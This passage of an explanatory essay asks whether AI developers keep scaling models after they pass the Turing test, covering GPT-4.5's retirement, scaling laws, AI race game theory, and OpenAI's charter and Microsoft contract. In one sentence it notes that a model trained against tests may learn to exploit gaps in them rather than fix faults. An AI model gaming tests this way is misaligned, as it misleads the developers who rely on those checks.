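Less than two months later, on 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired several older models from ChatGPT. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the notice, which lists GPT-4.5 among them, and describes how unhappy users were, mostly about losing the older GPT-4o. VentureBeat reported that customers on the plans for large organisations and universities could still use older models for 60 days. By 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, all paying users had GPT-4o back, but GPT-4.5 was "only available to Pro users due to GPUs", the chips that run the models.

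On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT altogether on 27 June, citing "limited usage". Usage was low partly because OpenAI had never offered the model to free users. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* dates the retirement to 26 June, a day earlier than announced. Old conversations with GPT-4.5 now continue with GPT-5.5.

### What OpenAI gained by switching to GPT-4.1

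OpenAI gave its reasons for replacing GPT‑4.5 in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. It said the new model did as well or better "on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency" (latency is the delay before a model answers). A spokesperson added, in an e-mail paraphrased by Techzine, that the company wanted to prioritize developing future models.

GPT-4.5 was far more expensive than GPT-4.1. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists $75 per million tokens a developer sends to the model and $150 per million it writes. GPT-4.1 cost $2 and $8. Summarizing a 15,000-word document (about 20,000 tokens) in 1,000 tokens would have cost $1.65 with GPT-4.5 and about five cents with GPT-4.1.

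The claim about performance is true of some abilities and false of others, as OpenAI's own figures show:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| Following hard instructions (OpenAI's internal test) | 54.0% | 49.1% |
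| Using earlier messages in a conversation (MultiChallenge) | 43.8% | 38.3% |

GPT-4.1 was much better at programming, which many API customers wanted it for. OpenAI replaced GPT-4.5 with it even though GPT-4.5 scored higher on MultiChallenge, the test in the table that most resembles ordinary conversation. The company grouped its full results into six categories, none of which measures how well a model passes for human: academic knowledge, coding, instruction following, long documents, vision and software tool use.

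When GPT-4.5 passed, it wasn't OpenAI's most capable model in every field. Four weeks before releasing it, the company had released o3-mini, a smaller model that works through a problem before answering. In the same set of results, o3-mini scored 87.3% on the mathematics test, more than twice GPT-4.5's score. GPT-4.5's pass would therefore have been a poor reason for OpenAI to stop improving its systems.

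A chip shortage probably mattered as well as the price. OpenAI blamed GPUs when it restricted GPT-4.5 to Pro users in August, and chips running an old model aren't available for a new one. The analyst Chandrasekaran had told TechTarget in April that OpenAI might be short of computing power. He also thought withdrawing a model two months after offering it to businesses was confusing, because many can't switch that quickly.

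### The users who wanted to keep it

Some developers were upset by GPT-4.5's removal. VentureBeat reported that users praised the model's tone and reliability, and that Ben Hyak, co-founder of the software company Raindrop.AI, called the removal "tragic". Another user asked what the model's purpose had been all along.

In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several people begged the company to raise the price instead of removing the model. One used it to teach young people because it could keep an encouraging tone while marking their physics and mathematics accurately. This user compared the decision to the guitar maker Fender announcing that its new guitar did better on benchmarks and then taking the old one away. Another user was sad to see the model go but was already reluctant to use it because of its cost.

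People who post in such a thread care the most, so their posts can't show what the typical customer thought. But their complaints fit the test results, since they valued GPT-4.5 for things the programming scores don't measure. OpenAI acknowledged this when it announced the withdrawal, and promised to carry the model's "creativity, writing quality, humor, and nuance" into later models. Nobody in the thread argued that OpenAI should keep GPT-4.5 because it had passed the Turing test.

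### OpenAI kept working on conversation too

OpenAI also kept working on human-like conversation, which a developer might plausibly stop doing after a pass even if it kept improving its models at mathematics and programming. In August 2025, a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made the model's default personality warmer because users had found it "too reserved and professional". It described GPT-5.1, released that November, as both smarter and more conversational. In May 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 to sound more natural in everyday exchanges. It also worked on speech, where machines were much further from passing. A June 2025 upgrade gave ChatGPT's voice more realistic pauses and emphasis, which OpenAI said would make it feel more "human-like".

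OpenAI made these changes to please customers, which is a different aim from deceiving a judge. When it launched GPT-5, it also let users choose a personality called Robot, which it described as precise and emotionless. A model that spoke this way would do badly in a Turing test, but some people evidently prefer it for work. GPT-5 still passed the test when Jones and Bergen gave it their persona prompt.

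OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 but kept improving its systems. By October 2026, it had put GPT-6 into ChatGPT and was releasing the first GPT-6.1 models.

### Meta's next models

Meta, which developed the other model that passed in the first trial, also kept developing its models. It had released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024. By December it offered Llama 3.3, which was about a sixth of the size and, according to Meta, performed similarly at much lower cost. On 5 April 2025, five days after Jones and Bergen posted their results, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It also described a far larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training.

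Companies need months to prepare a model, so Meta must have been working on Llama 4, and OpenAI on GPT-4.1, well before either could have read about the pass. Their next releases therefore aren't evidence of how either company responded. The better evidence is that neither changed course in the months that followed, when both had had time to think about it.

Meta couldn't have retired LLaMa-3.1-405B as completely as OpenAI retired GPT-4.5, because it had published the model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power could keep running a downloaded copy. Jones and Bergen could use LLaMa again in their 15-minute games but had to replace GPT-4.5. A company that wanted to withdraw a model because it could pass for human could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

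### What OpenAI's leaders said about the test

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have decided years earlier that the Turing test wasn't worth pursuing. According to notes that a listener posted after a question session in 2021, Altman said that GPT-5 might be able to pass, but that it probably wouldn't be worth the effort. The note-taker warned that the notes weren't verbatim, and another attendee complained that they badly misrepresented Altman. That attendee recalled that Altman was asked how far away a pass was, and said it was feasible in the near term but would take a lot of work that was better spent elsewhere.

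The two accounts differ mainly in how confident Altman sounded about GPT-5. In both, he says that OpenAI had better things to do, and according to a third, the company didn't plan to try to pass the test. That part is probably reliable, though the notes shouldn't be quoted as his exact words. OpenAI didn't need to make the effort, because a model it had built for other purposes passed with a persona prompt written by two university researchers.

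Altman was speaking of the test as a thing of the past before any model had passed the three-party version. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2024, he said he had always thought of it as a "very clear milestone", but that there had been a fuzzy period, the test had rushed by and "no one cared", according to a recording published by Latent Space. Jones and Bergen posted their results almost six months later, so he can't have been reacting to GPT-4.5's pass.

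He had been asked how close OpenAI was to AGI, and he used the Turing test to argue that people would probably never agree on when AGI had been reached either. He expected progress to accelerate smoothly, and thought the only event that might feel like a real break was the arrival of an AI system much better at AI research than all of OpenAI.

A year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-3 had given the first glimmer of "the spiritual Turing test getting passed". GPT-3 dates from 2020, about five years before Jones and Bergen reported the first pass in a three-party test. By a "spiritual" pass he must have meant the general impression of talking to something intelligent, which has no pass mark. He went straight on to his next hope, AI doing new science, and said that GPT-5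 had given a similar glimmer of it and that GPT-6 might really do it.

OpenAI itself used the whooshing phrase in *AI progress and recommendations*, a statement of 6 November 2025 signed by the company rather than by Altman. OpenAI wrote that when "the popular conception of the Turing test" went by, many people at the company found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going". People had talked about the milestone for decades, and then "not much about the world changed". OpenAI then turned immediately to existing systems that could beat the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. It thought these systems were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to being an AI researcher.

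In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard observed that GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test hardly made the news. Altman later suggested that AGI had also gone "whooshing by" and proposed that everyone turn to defining superintelligence. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as then saying, "Okay, what's next?"

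### A milestone that OpenAI had never adopted

OpenAI and Meta kept improving their systems after those systems passed the Turing test, which is enough to refute the claim that any developer whose system passes will stop. Their behavior is much weaker evidence about what a developer would do after reaching a goal of its own. OpenAI neither set the pass mark nor ran the trial, and by all accounts it had decided not to aim for a pass.

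OpenAI did connect slowing down with a different milestone, recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems could build better versions of themselves. In the November 2025 statement, it said that safety research could help decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems came closer to that point. The suggestion was tentative, since OpenAI set no measurable threshold and did not promise to slow down if its rivals wouldn't. Still, OpenAI had reacted to the passing of the Turing test with mild surprise, and it was willing to discuss a slowdown over a capability it considered dangerous.

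## Why developers keep scaling past human-like conversation

OpenAI and Meta had no technical reason to stop when their models passed the Turing test. A language model's errors in predicting text keep shrinking as developers scale it up with more parameters, data and computing power. This trend doesn't change when the model becomes able to pass for a person. The companies also had customers who wanted other abilities and rivals who wanted to get ahead.

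### Predicting text

During training, a language model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learnt, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model's average error is its *loss*, which is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, dropping the minus sign and averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

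In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss to more than 400 trained models. It usually goes by the name of their own model, Chinchilla, and comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The middle term is the error from having too small a model, and the last is the error from having too little data. The 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next.

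Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.814. The smaller model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and the larger model's to a choice among 6.1. At the formula's limit, the figure would be 5.4. The larger model needs about a hundred times as much computation, since training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

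The curve between these two models is smooth, and no point on it could correspond to passing the Turing test, because the same model can pass or fail depending on its prompt. GPT-4.5 passed with a persona prompt and failed without one, though the formula would give it the same loss both times because its parameters and training data were the same.

To reach the limit of 1.69, a model would have to predict text better than any one person could, because it would have to predict chess columns, tax law and teenagers' messages as well as the preceding words allow. A model that learns to predict everybody gains from knowledge that no single writer has, so it isn't limited to one writer's ability, as a model that imitates a single writer would be.

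Developers can't tell from a lower loss which abilities the next model will gain. It might get better at programming while its conversation stays the same. But if the loss has fallen with every increase in scale, they have good reason to expect that another increase will lower it again.

### How well the formula has lasted

The Chinchilla formula is now mainly of historical interest, though its general form has survived. It replaced advice from 2020 that favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, that advice was wrong because it relied on the early stages of training runs, before the models had finished learning. Earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 were trained on one or two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

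The constants in the formula are unreliable. For the computing budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model (5.76 × 10^23 arithmetic operations), the constants above imply that the best model would have about 32 billion parameters. Hoffmann's team gave 40 billion using the same method, then built Chinchilla with 70 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and traced the problem to a fitting program that stopped too early and results that were rounded too much. The margins of error reported by Hoffmann's team were also implausibly narrow. Justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 experiments, and the team probably ran fewer than 500.

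*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the scaling law on a different collection of text and put the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly what Chinchilla had. The refit used the same exponent, 0.353, for parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that when the exponents are equal, the best ratio of data to parameters stays the same at every scale. The refit's constants imply a limit of about 1.87 instead of 1.69. The limit therefore depends on the text and on the fit, which is another reason not to mistake it for a property of human conversation.

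The formula also becomes less accurate when forecasting much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports fitting it to small training runs and testing it on larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The forecasts worsened as that gap grew. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that cut the error in forecasts for larger models by about two-thirds on one collection of runs, but it barely improved the most distant forecasts. A developer about to spend 100 times as much on training can therefore expect a lower loss without knowing exactly how much lower.

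Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio strictly, because it minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects to answer billions of questions may prefer a smaller model trained on far more data, because each answer then costs less. OpenAI chose the cheaper GPT-4.1 over GPT-4.5 because of similar concerns about running costs.

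### Tasks that a program can check

Developers have since added another kind of training, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem, four of which reach the right answer. Training then makes the steps in those four more likely and the steps in the others less likely. For software tasks, the checking program runs the model's code against a set of tests.

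Training that uses a checker to grade solutions has no ceiling at human level, because the checker doesn't compare them with what a person would have written. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed people at Go in much the same way, by learning from the results of its own games. Training with a checker also explains how o3-mini could do so much better at mathematics than the larger GPT-4.5, and why size and data were no longer enough to predict what a model could do.

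The method works best where the checker is hard to cheat. A model that has to make a program pass its tests may learn to exploit a gap in the tests instead of fixing the fault. Essays and business plans can't be tested the way code can, so developers must rely on ratings from people or another model. Developers could also reward a model for fooling the judges in a Turing test, but that reward would stop helping the model improve once it fooled them every time, whereas developers could still give it harder mathematics problems.

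### What customers pay for

Small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal to a software company that pays for AI help with its code, especially when it uses an *agent*, a system that carries out a job of many steps by itself. Suppose that a job has 20 steps and that one mistake ruins it. Two agents might chat equally well, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 36% of its jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%.

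Imitating people more convincingly could make the product worse, because the model would have to reply more slowly and leave out things most people don't know. Someone with a broken database wants a fast answer that draws on more knowledge of databases than they have. Customers do value a pleasant manner, as the complaints about GPT-4.5's removal showed, but a model can be pleasant and still obviously be a machine.

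Some businesses, such as companion apps, games and telephone services, sell human-like conversation. A developer that served only these customers would have more reason to be satisfied with passing the test, though the customers might still ask for a better voice or a longer memory. Fraudsters would also pay for a convincing imitation of a person.

The market for all these uses has grown quickly, but the latest figures are rough. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). On 29 September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. The Business Times had reported a little over $40 billion in mid-August, so either revenue grew by about three-quarters in seven weeks or the two reports measured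 different things. Reuters reported at the end of July that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion, citing one source, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

Annualised revenue also overstates a fast-growing company's sales over the past year. It is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so a single month of $5 billion gives an annualised revenue of $60 billion. It doesn't subtract costs, so it can rise while the company loses money.

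Investment figures are firmer because listed companies announce their spending plans to shareholders. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on buildings and equipment, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Businesses that buy AI have not yet reported comparable gains. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share that reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

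Investors are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. Bloomberg reported in September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is 20 times the highest estimate of its annualised revenue. A company would have trouble justifying such a valuation if it told investors its models were good enough.

A company that stopped training new models could still make money for a while by selling its existing one, since it would avoid the high cost of training. How long that lasted would depend on when a rival offered something better.

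### A stop-or-continue game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that passes the Turing test, and each must decide whether to keep improving it. If both stop, they share the market and save the cost of training. If both continue, they still share the market but pay for training. If only one continues, it takes most of the other's customers. The numbers below are illustrative, with A's payoff first in each cell.

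| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A continues** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

A does better by continuing, whether B stops (9 instead of 6) or continues (4 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 4 each, although both would prefer to stop together and get 6 each. A company in this position could sincerely call for the whole industry to slow down while continuing its own training.

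Stopping becomes stable if continuing is dangerous enough to the developers themselves. Suppose that whenever either of them continues, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 30 points. That takes an average of 6 points from every cell except the one where both stop:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | −5, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

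If B stops, A now prefers to stop too, because 6 is better than 3. But if B continues, A still prefers to continue, because −2 is better than −5. Both stopping and both continuing are stable, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With these numbers, both stopping is stable when the chance of disaster is above 10%. The developers also have to believe in the danger, and they would give less weight to a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

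A penalty could make stopping the better choice whatever the other developer did. A regulator would have to fine developers that continued, and the average fine would have to exceed 3 points, counting those that escaped detection as zero. In the first game, neither developer would then need to trust its rival.

The two developers might also keep an agreement without a regulator if they faced the same choice every year. Suppose each would respond to a breach by scaling every year from then on. A developer that broke the agreement would then earn 9 points in the first year and 4 in each later year, compared with 6 a year for keeping it. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if a developer values next year's points at least 60% as much as this year's. If a developer could train in secret for three years before its rival noticed, that threshold would rise to 84%.

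Passing the Turing test doesn't create any of these conditions. It adds no penalty and gives little information about danger. Developers could agree to both stop once a model passes, but the test would be a poor choice for this because either could avoid a pass by training its model to identify itself as a machine.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the best-known formal model of such a race to examine how much developers neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30%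 chance of causing a disaster.

Unlike the developers in a simple contest, the teams may also care who wins. In the model, this is called *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for another team to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because a team that is far ahead gains little by reducing safety.

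More information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts safety to stay in front when it sees that its rival is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability, since a larger field is more likely to include a very capable team that can be careful and still be likely to win.

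Armstrong and colleagues don't give their teams the option of leaving the race, and even a perfectly safe team is still trying to build the AI. So their model helps explain why competing developers might take risks, but it can't show that they would keep going if others stopped. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that caution always slows a team down, whereas a company that hurries could lose ground if its unsafe system drives away customers.

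### Is it really a race?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people are too quick to assume a race. She starts with an ordinary arms race in which building weapons costs 1 unit and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other, so building is always the better choice. She then supposes that building anything has a 50% chance of destroying everything both sides own. On average, a side that builds alone now loses 1 unit, while two sides that refrain lose nothing. Each side's best choice is therefore to do what the other does, as in the second table above.

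With Grace's payoffs, once the chance of destruction passes 45%, a side does best to refrain if the other refrains too. Above 90%, it should refrain even if the other builds. These thresholds are high because she counts destruction as no worse than losing everything to the rival. She says she made the numbers up and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. A larger loss would lower the thresholds.

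In a more detailed model, Grace finds a case for going slowly even when disaster is fairly unlikely and the rival is racing. Grace assumes that unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre state, and that one side's safety work is half as useful to the other side as to itself. In that case, the more cautious side should put everything into safety and let its rival win, because its research can bring the rival halfway to full safety. The answer depends on the assumptions, and would change a great deal if the rival ignored the research.

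The same essay lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement. So the prospect of profit doesn't always lead people to develop a technology. But unlike AI, cloning never had hundreds of millions of users or a place in most large companies' budgets, and it's easier to keep people away from a product they have never used.

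In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) replies to people who point out that the companies are plainly racing. She argues that people can race even when it isn't in their interest, and compares the companies to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another city will get its horse in first, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. This is a good argument against treating a race as inevitable, but less useful for predicting what a company will do, since a company acts on the incentives it believes it has.

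Grace argues in Time that developers' incentives may differ from everyone else's. Most people have little to gain if Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors hoping for fame and fortune may gain a lot. They can therefore have reason to race even when racing is foolish for the public, unless the danger, a law or an agreement changes their incentives.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's train

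In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines would not stop at human ability. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and wouldn't guess what principles they might use.

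Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints a passage in which Good called the first machine far above human level at everything "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Levesque recalls that his generation similarly thought a machine that passed the Turing test would have finished their work for them. In Good's version, though, human inventors could stop only because machines had taken over the job of improving machines. The models that have passed the test so far are also well short of the machine he described, since they needed help to seem like a teenager.

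The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI would probably advance quickly from human level to far beyond it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares AI progress to a train that may not stop, or even slow down, at a station called Humanville. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he wrote that human-level machines were very likely if science continued to progress, and that superintelligence would follow shortly afterwards. Human ability is a landmark for people, but there is no particular reason a machine should be harder to improve just above that level than just below it.

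Developers could try to stop AI from improving past human-like conversation by putting the machine's design into chips that it couldn't alter. That might prevent the machine from rewriting itself, but its makers would still know how they built it and could build a better one. They might also copy the design into ordinary software.

Bostrom's image of a train passing Humanville Station is useful for countering the idea that AI progress would naturally stop at human level, but it leaves out the people who control that progress. A company decides whether to pay for another training run, and governments can tell it not to. Even if AI can improve beyond human level, people could choose to stop there, though they would first have to agree on what counts as human level.

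### Thorstad's objections and the limits of scaling

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve explosively. To show how strong the claim of explosive improvement is, he describes one of Bostrom's models, in which a machine takes seven and a half months to double its intelligence. Just before the end of the eighteenth month, it is a thousand times more intelligent than at the start, and its intelligence then goes to infinity. Thorstad thinks such an unusual prediction needs unusually good evidence.

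Thorstad expects progress to become harder because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Chip designers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies made up for it by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers wouldn't remove this problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject being studied.

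A single slow step can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. A machine could design a better chip in an afternoon, but building the factory might still take years. Chips also face physical limits, as transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

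Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought, at best, steady linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. The Chinchilla formula partly supports him, since a hundredfold increase in computation only halved the avoidable part of the loss. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Steady growth in a chess program's Elo rating is exponential growth in its odds of winning, because every 200 points it gains multiplies its odds against the same opponent by about three.

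His strongest objections concern the speed of improvement. Good's argument shows that better machines could help design still better ones, but not how much better each generation would be, so nobody should be confident of an intelligence explosion. But developers don't need an explosion to keep improving their systems. A company will train another model if it expects the improvement to earn more than it costs, which may be the case even when progress is slow.

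Developers could also run short of human text. Under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.853 if its training data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, because the error from having too little data would remain. Developers therefore need more text to get the full benefit of a larger model, but the supply of human writing is limited. They can get around this limit with tasks whose answers can be checked, because a model can learn from the results of its own attempts. A shortage of human writing would push developers further towards mathematics and programming, and away from imitating people.

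Rising cost is more likely than human-like conversation to stop developers from scaling. Suppose a training run costs $100 million. If the developer had to increase both the parameters and the data tenfold each time, and computing got no cheaper, the next run would cost $10 billion and the one after that $1 trillion. Each step would roughly halve the avoidable loss, so the developer would be paying 100 times more for about half the improvement of the previous step. Better chips and methods reduce the bill, but investors could still decide that the next model isn't worth it, particularly if the developer's customers don't become more profitable. That decision would depend on the price of computing and the expected sales, and it could come at any level of conversational ability. Even if the developer stopped scaling, it could look for cheaper ways to keep improving its models.

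## The milestones in OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

A developer that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and influence to them. OpenAI nevertheless promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing if a suitable rival came close to building AGI first. It later agreed with Microsoft that reaching AGI would change each company's rights and obligations. OpenAI chose AGI as a goal and ignored the Turing test, so these two documents are better evidence of how a developer treats a milestone it takes seriously.

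### The promise to step aside

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI before it did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

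A 50% chance over two years corresponds to about 29% a year, if the chance is the same in both years. Someone who gave the rival a 35% chance each year would get 58% over two years and say that OpenAI should step aside, while someone who gave it 25% would get 44% and say that OpenAI needn't. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival had good values and cared enough about safety, with no agreed test for either. It would have a motive to find fault, since approving the rival would mean abandoning its own attempt.

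Even if OpenAI kept the promise, research would continue. Its staff would help the leading project, which might then reach AGI sooner. Only the competition between the two would end, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, that competition tempts developers to neglect safety. For this reason, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap.

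### Does the promise still stand?

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal and policy advocates who monitor the company. The group found that OpenAI had said little publicly about how it viewed the promise, and asked the company to confirm the commitment and describe its preparations. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the conditions, and the group did not claim that one does.

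There are signs that OpenAI has moved away from its promise to step aside for a rival. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles to guide the company's work, and none of them includes that promise. Altman did not withdraw it, though, and he said that OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles changed, so Euronews (2026) went a little too far in concluding that the company would no longer step aside. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could mean a pause, but he named no trigger for one and did not offer to let anyone else take the lead. In June, OpenAI (2026) presented the same five principles in its public policy agenda.

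Altman may have reasons besides profit for dropping the clause. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he compares AGI to a "ring of power" and says the only solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Combining the leading developers' work in one project would make the race safer, but it would also give whoever ran the project a great deal of power. Commercial pressure is another reason to drop the clause. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* cites a report by The Information that Altman told staff OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. A company that believes this will find it hard to help a competitor win.

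California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, might be able to hold OpenAI to the clause. OpenAI signed an agreement with the attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's new for-profit corporation to publish the charter, and describes the charter as the principles the corporation "will use" to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain describes the agreement as requiring the corporation to adopt the charter, which goes further than the text. A lawyer could argue that the words "will use" commit OpenAI to act on the clause, and a San Francisco court would hear the dispute. But the agreement does not list a change to the charter among the events that require 21 days' notice, and it provides no way to establish that a rival was close to AGI.

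### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and received rights to its technology. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have lost its privileged access once OpenAI officially recognised that AGI had arrived, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that only OpenAI's board could decide this. OpenAI could therefore have improved its position by announcing AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early.

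OpenAI was the judge of both milestones. The contract gave it a reason to say that it had built AGI, and the charter gave it a reason to deny that a rival was close.

The contract reportedly also defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Tech Trenches' newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* says the companies agreed to this definition in 2023, and attributes the claim to The Information by way of TechCrunch. This is third-hand, and the companies did not mention such a figure when they announced their later revisions. If the report is right, the definition would have protected Microsoft from a declaration of AGI made before OpenAI's systems could earn that much.

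Profit is far easier to measure than whether a system outperforms people at most work. But profit depends on prices and competition as well as on what a system can do. A system that could do nearly every job might earn little if several companies sold equally good ones at cost, while a much less capable system might make $100 billion in profit if enough people subscribed for long enough.

### Two revisions in six months

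OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in a joint statement on 28 October 2025. The terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies did not say who would appoint the panel or which definition of AGI it would use. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second revision, which removed AGI from the financial terms.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
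|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | no panel, and no duty to declare it |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | until AGI | ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned in the announcement |
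| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

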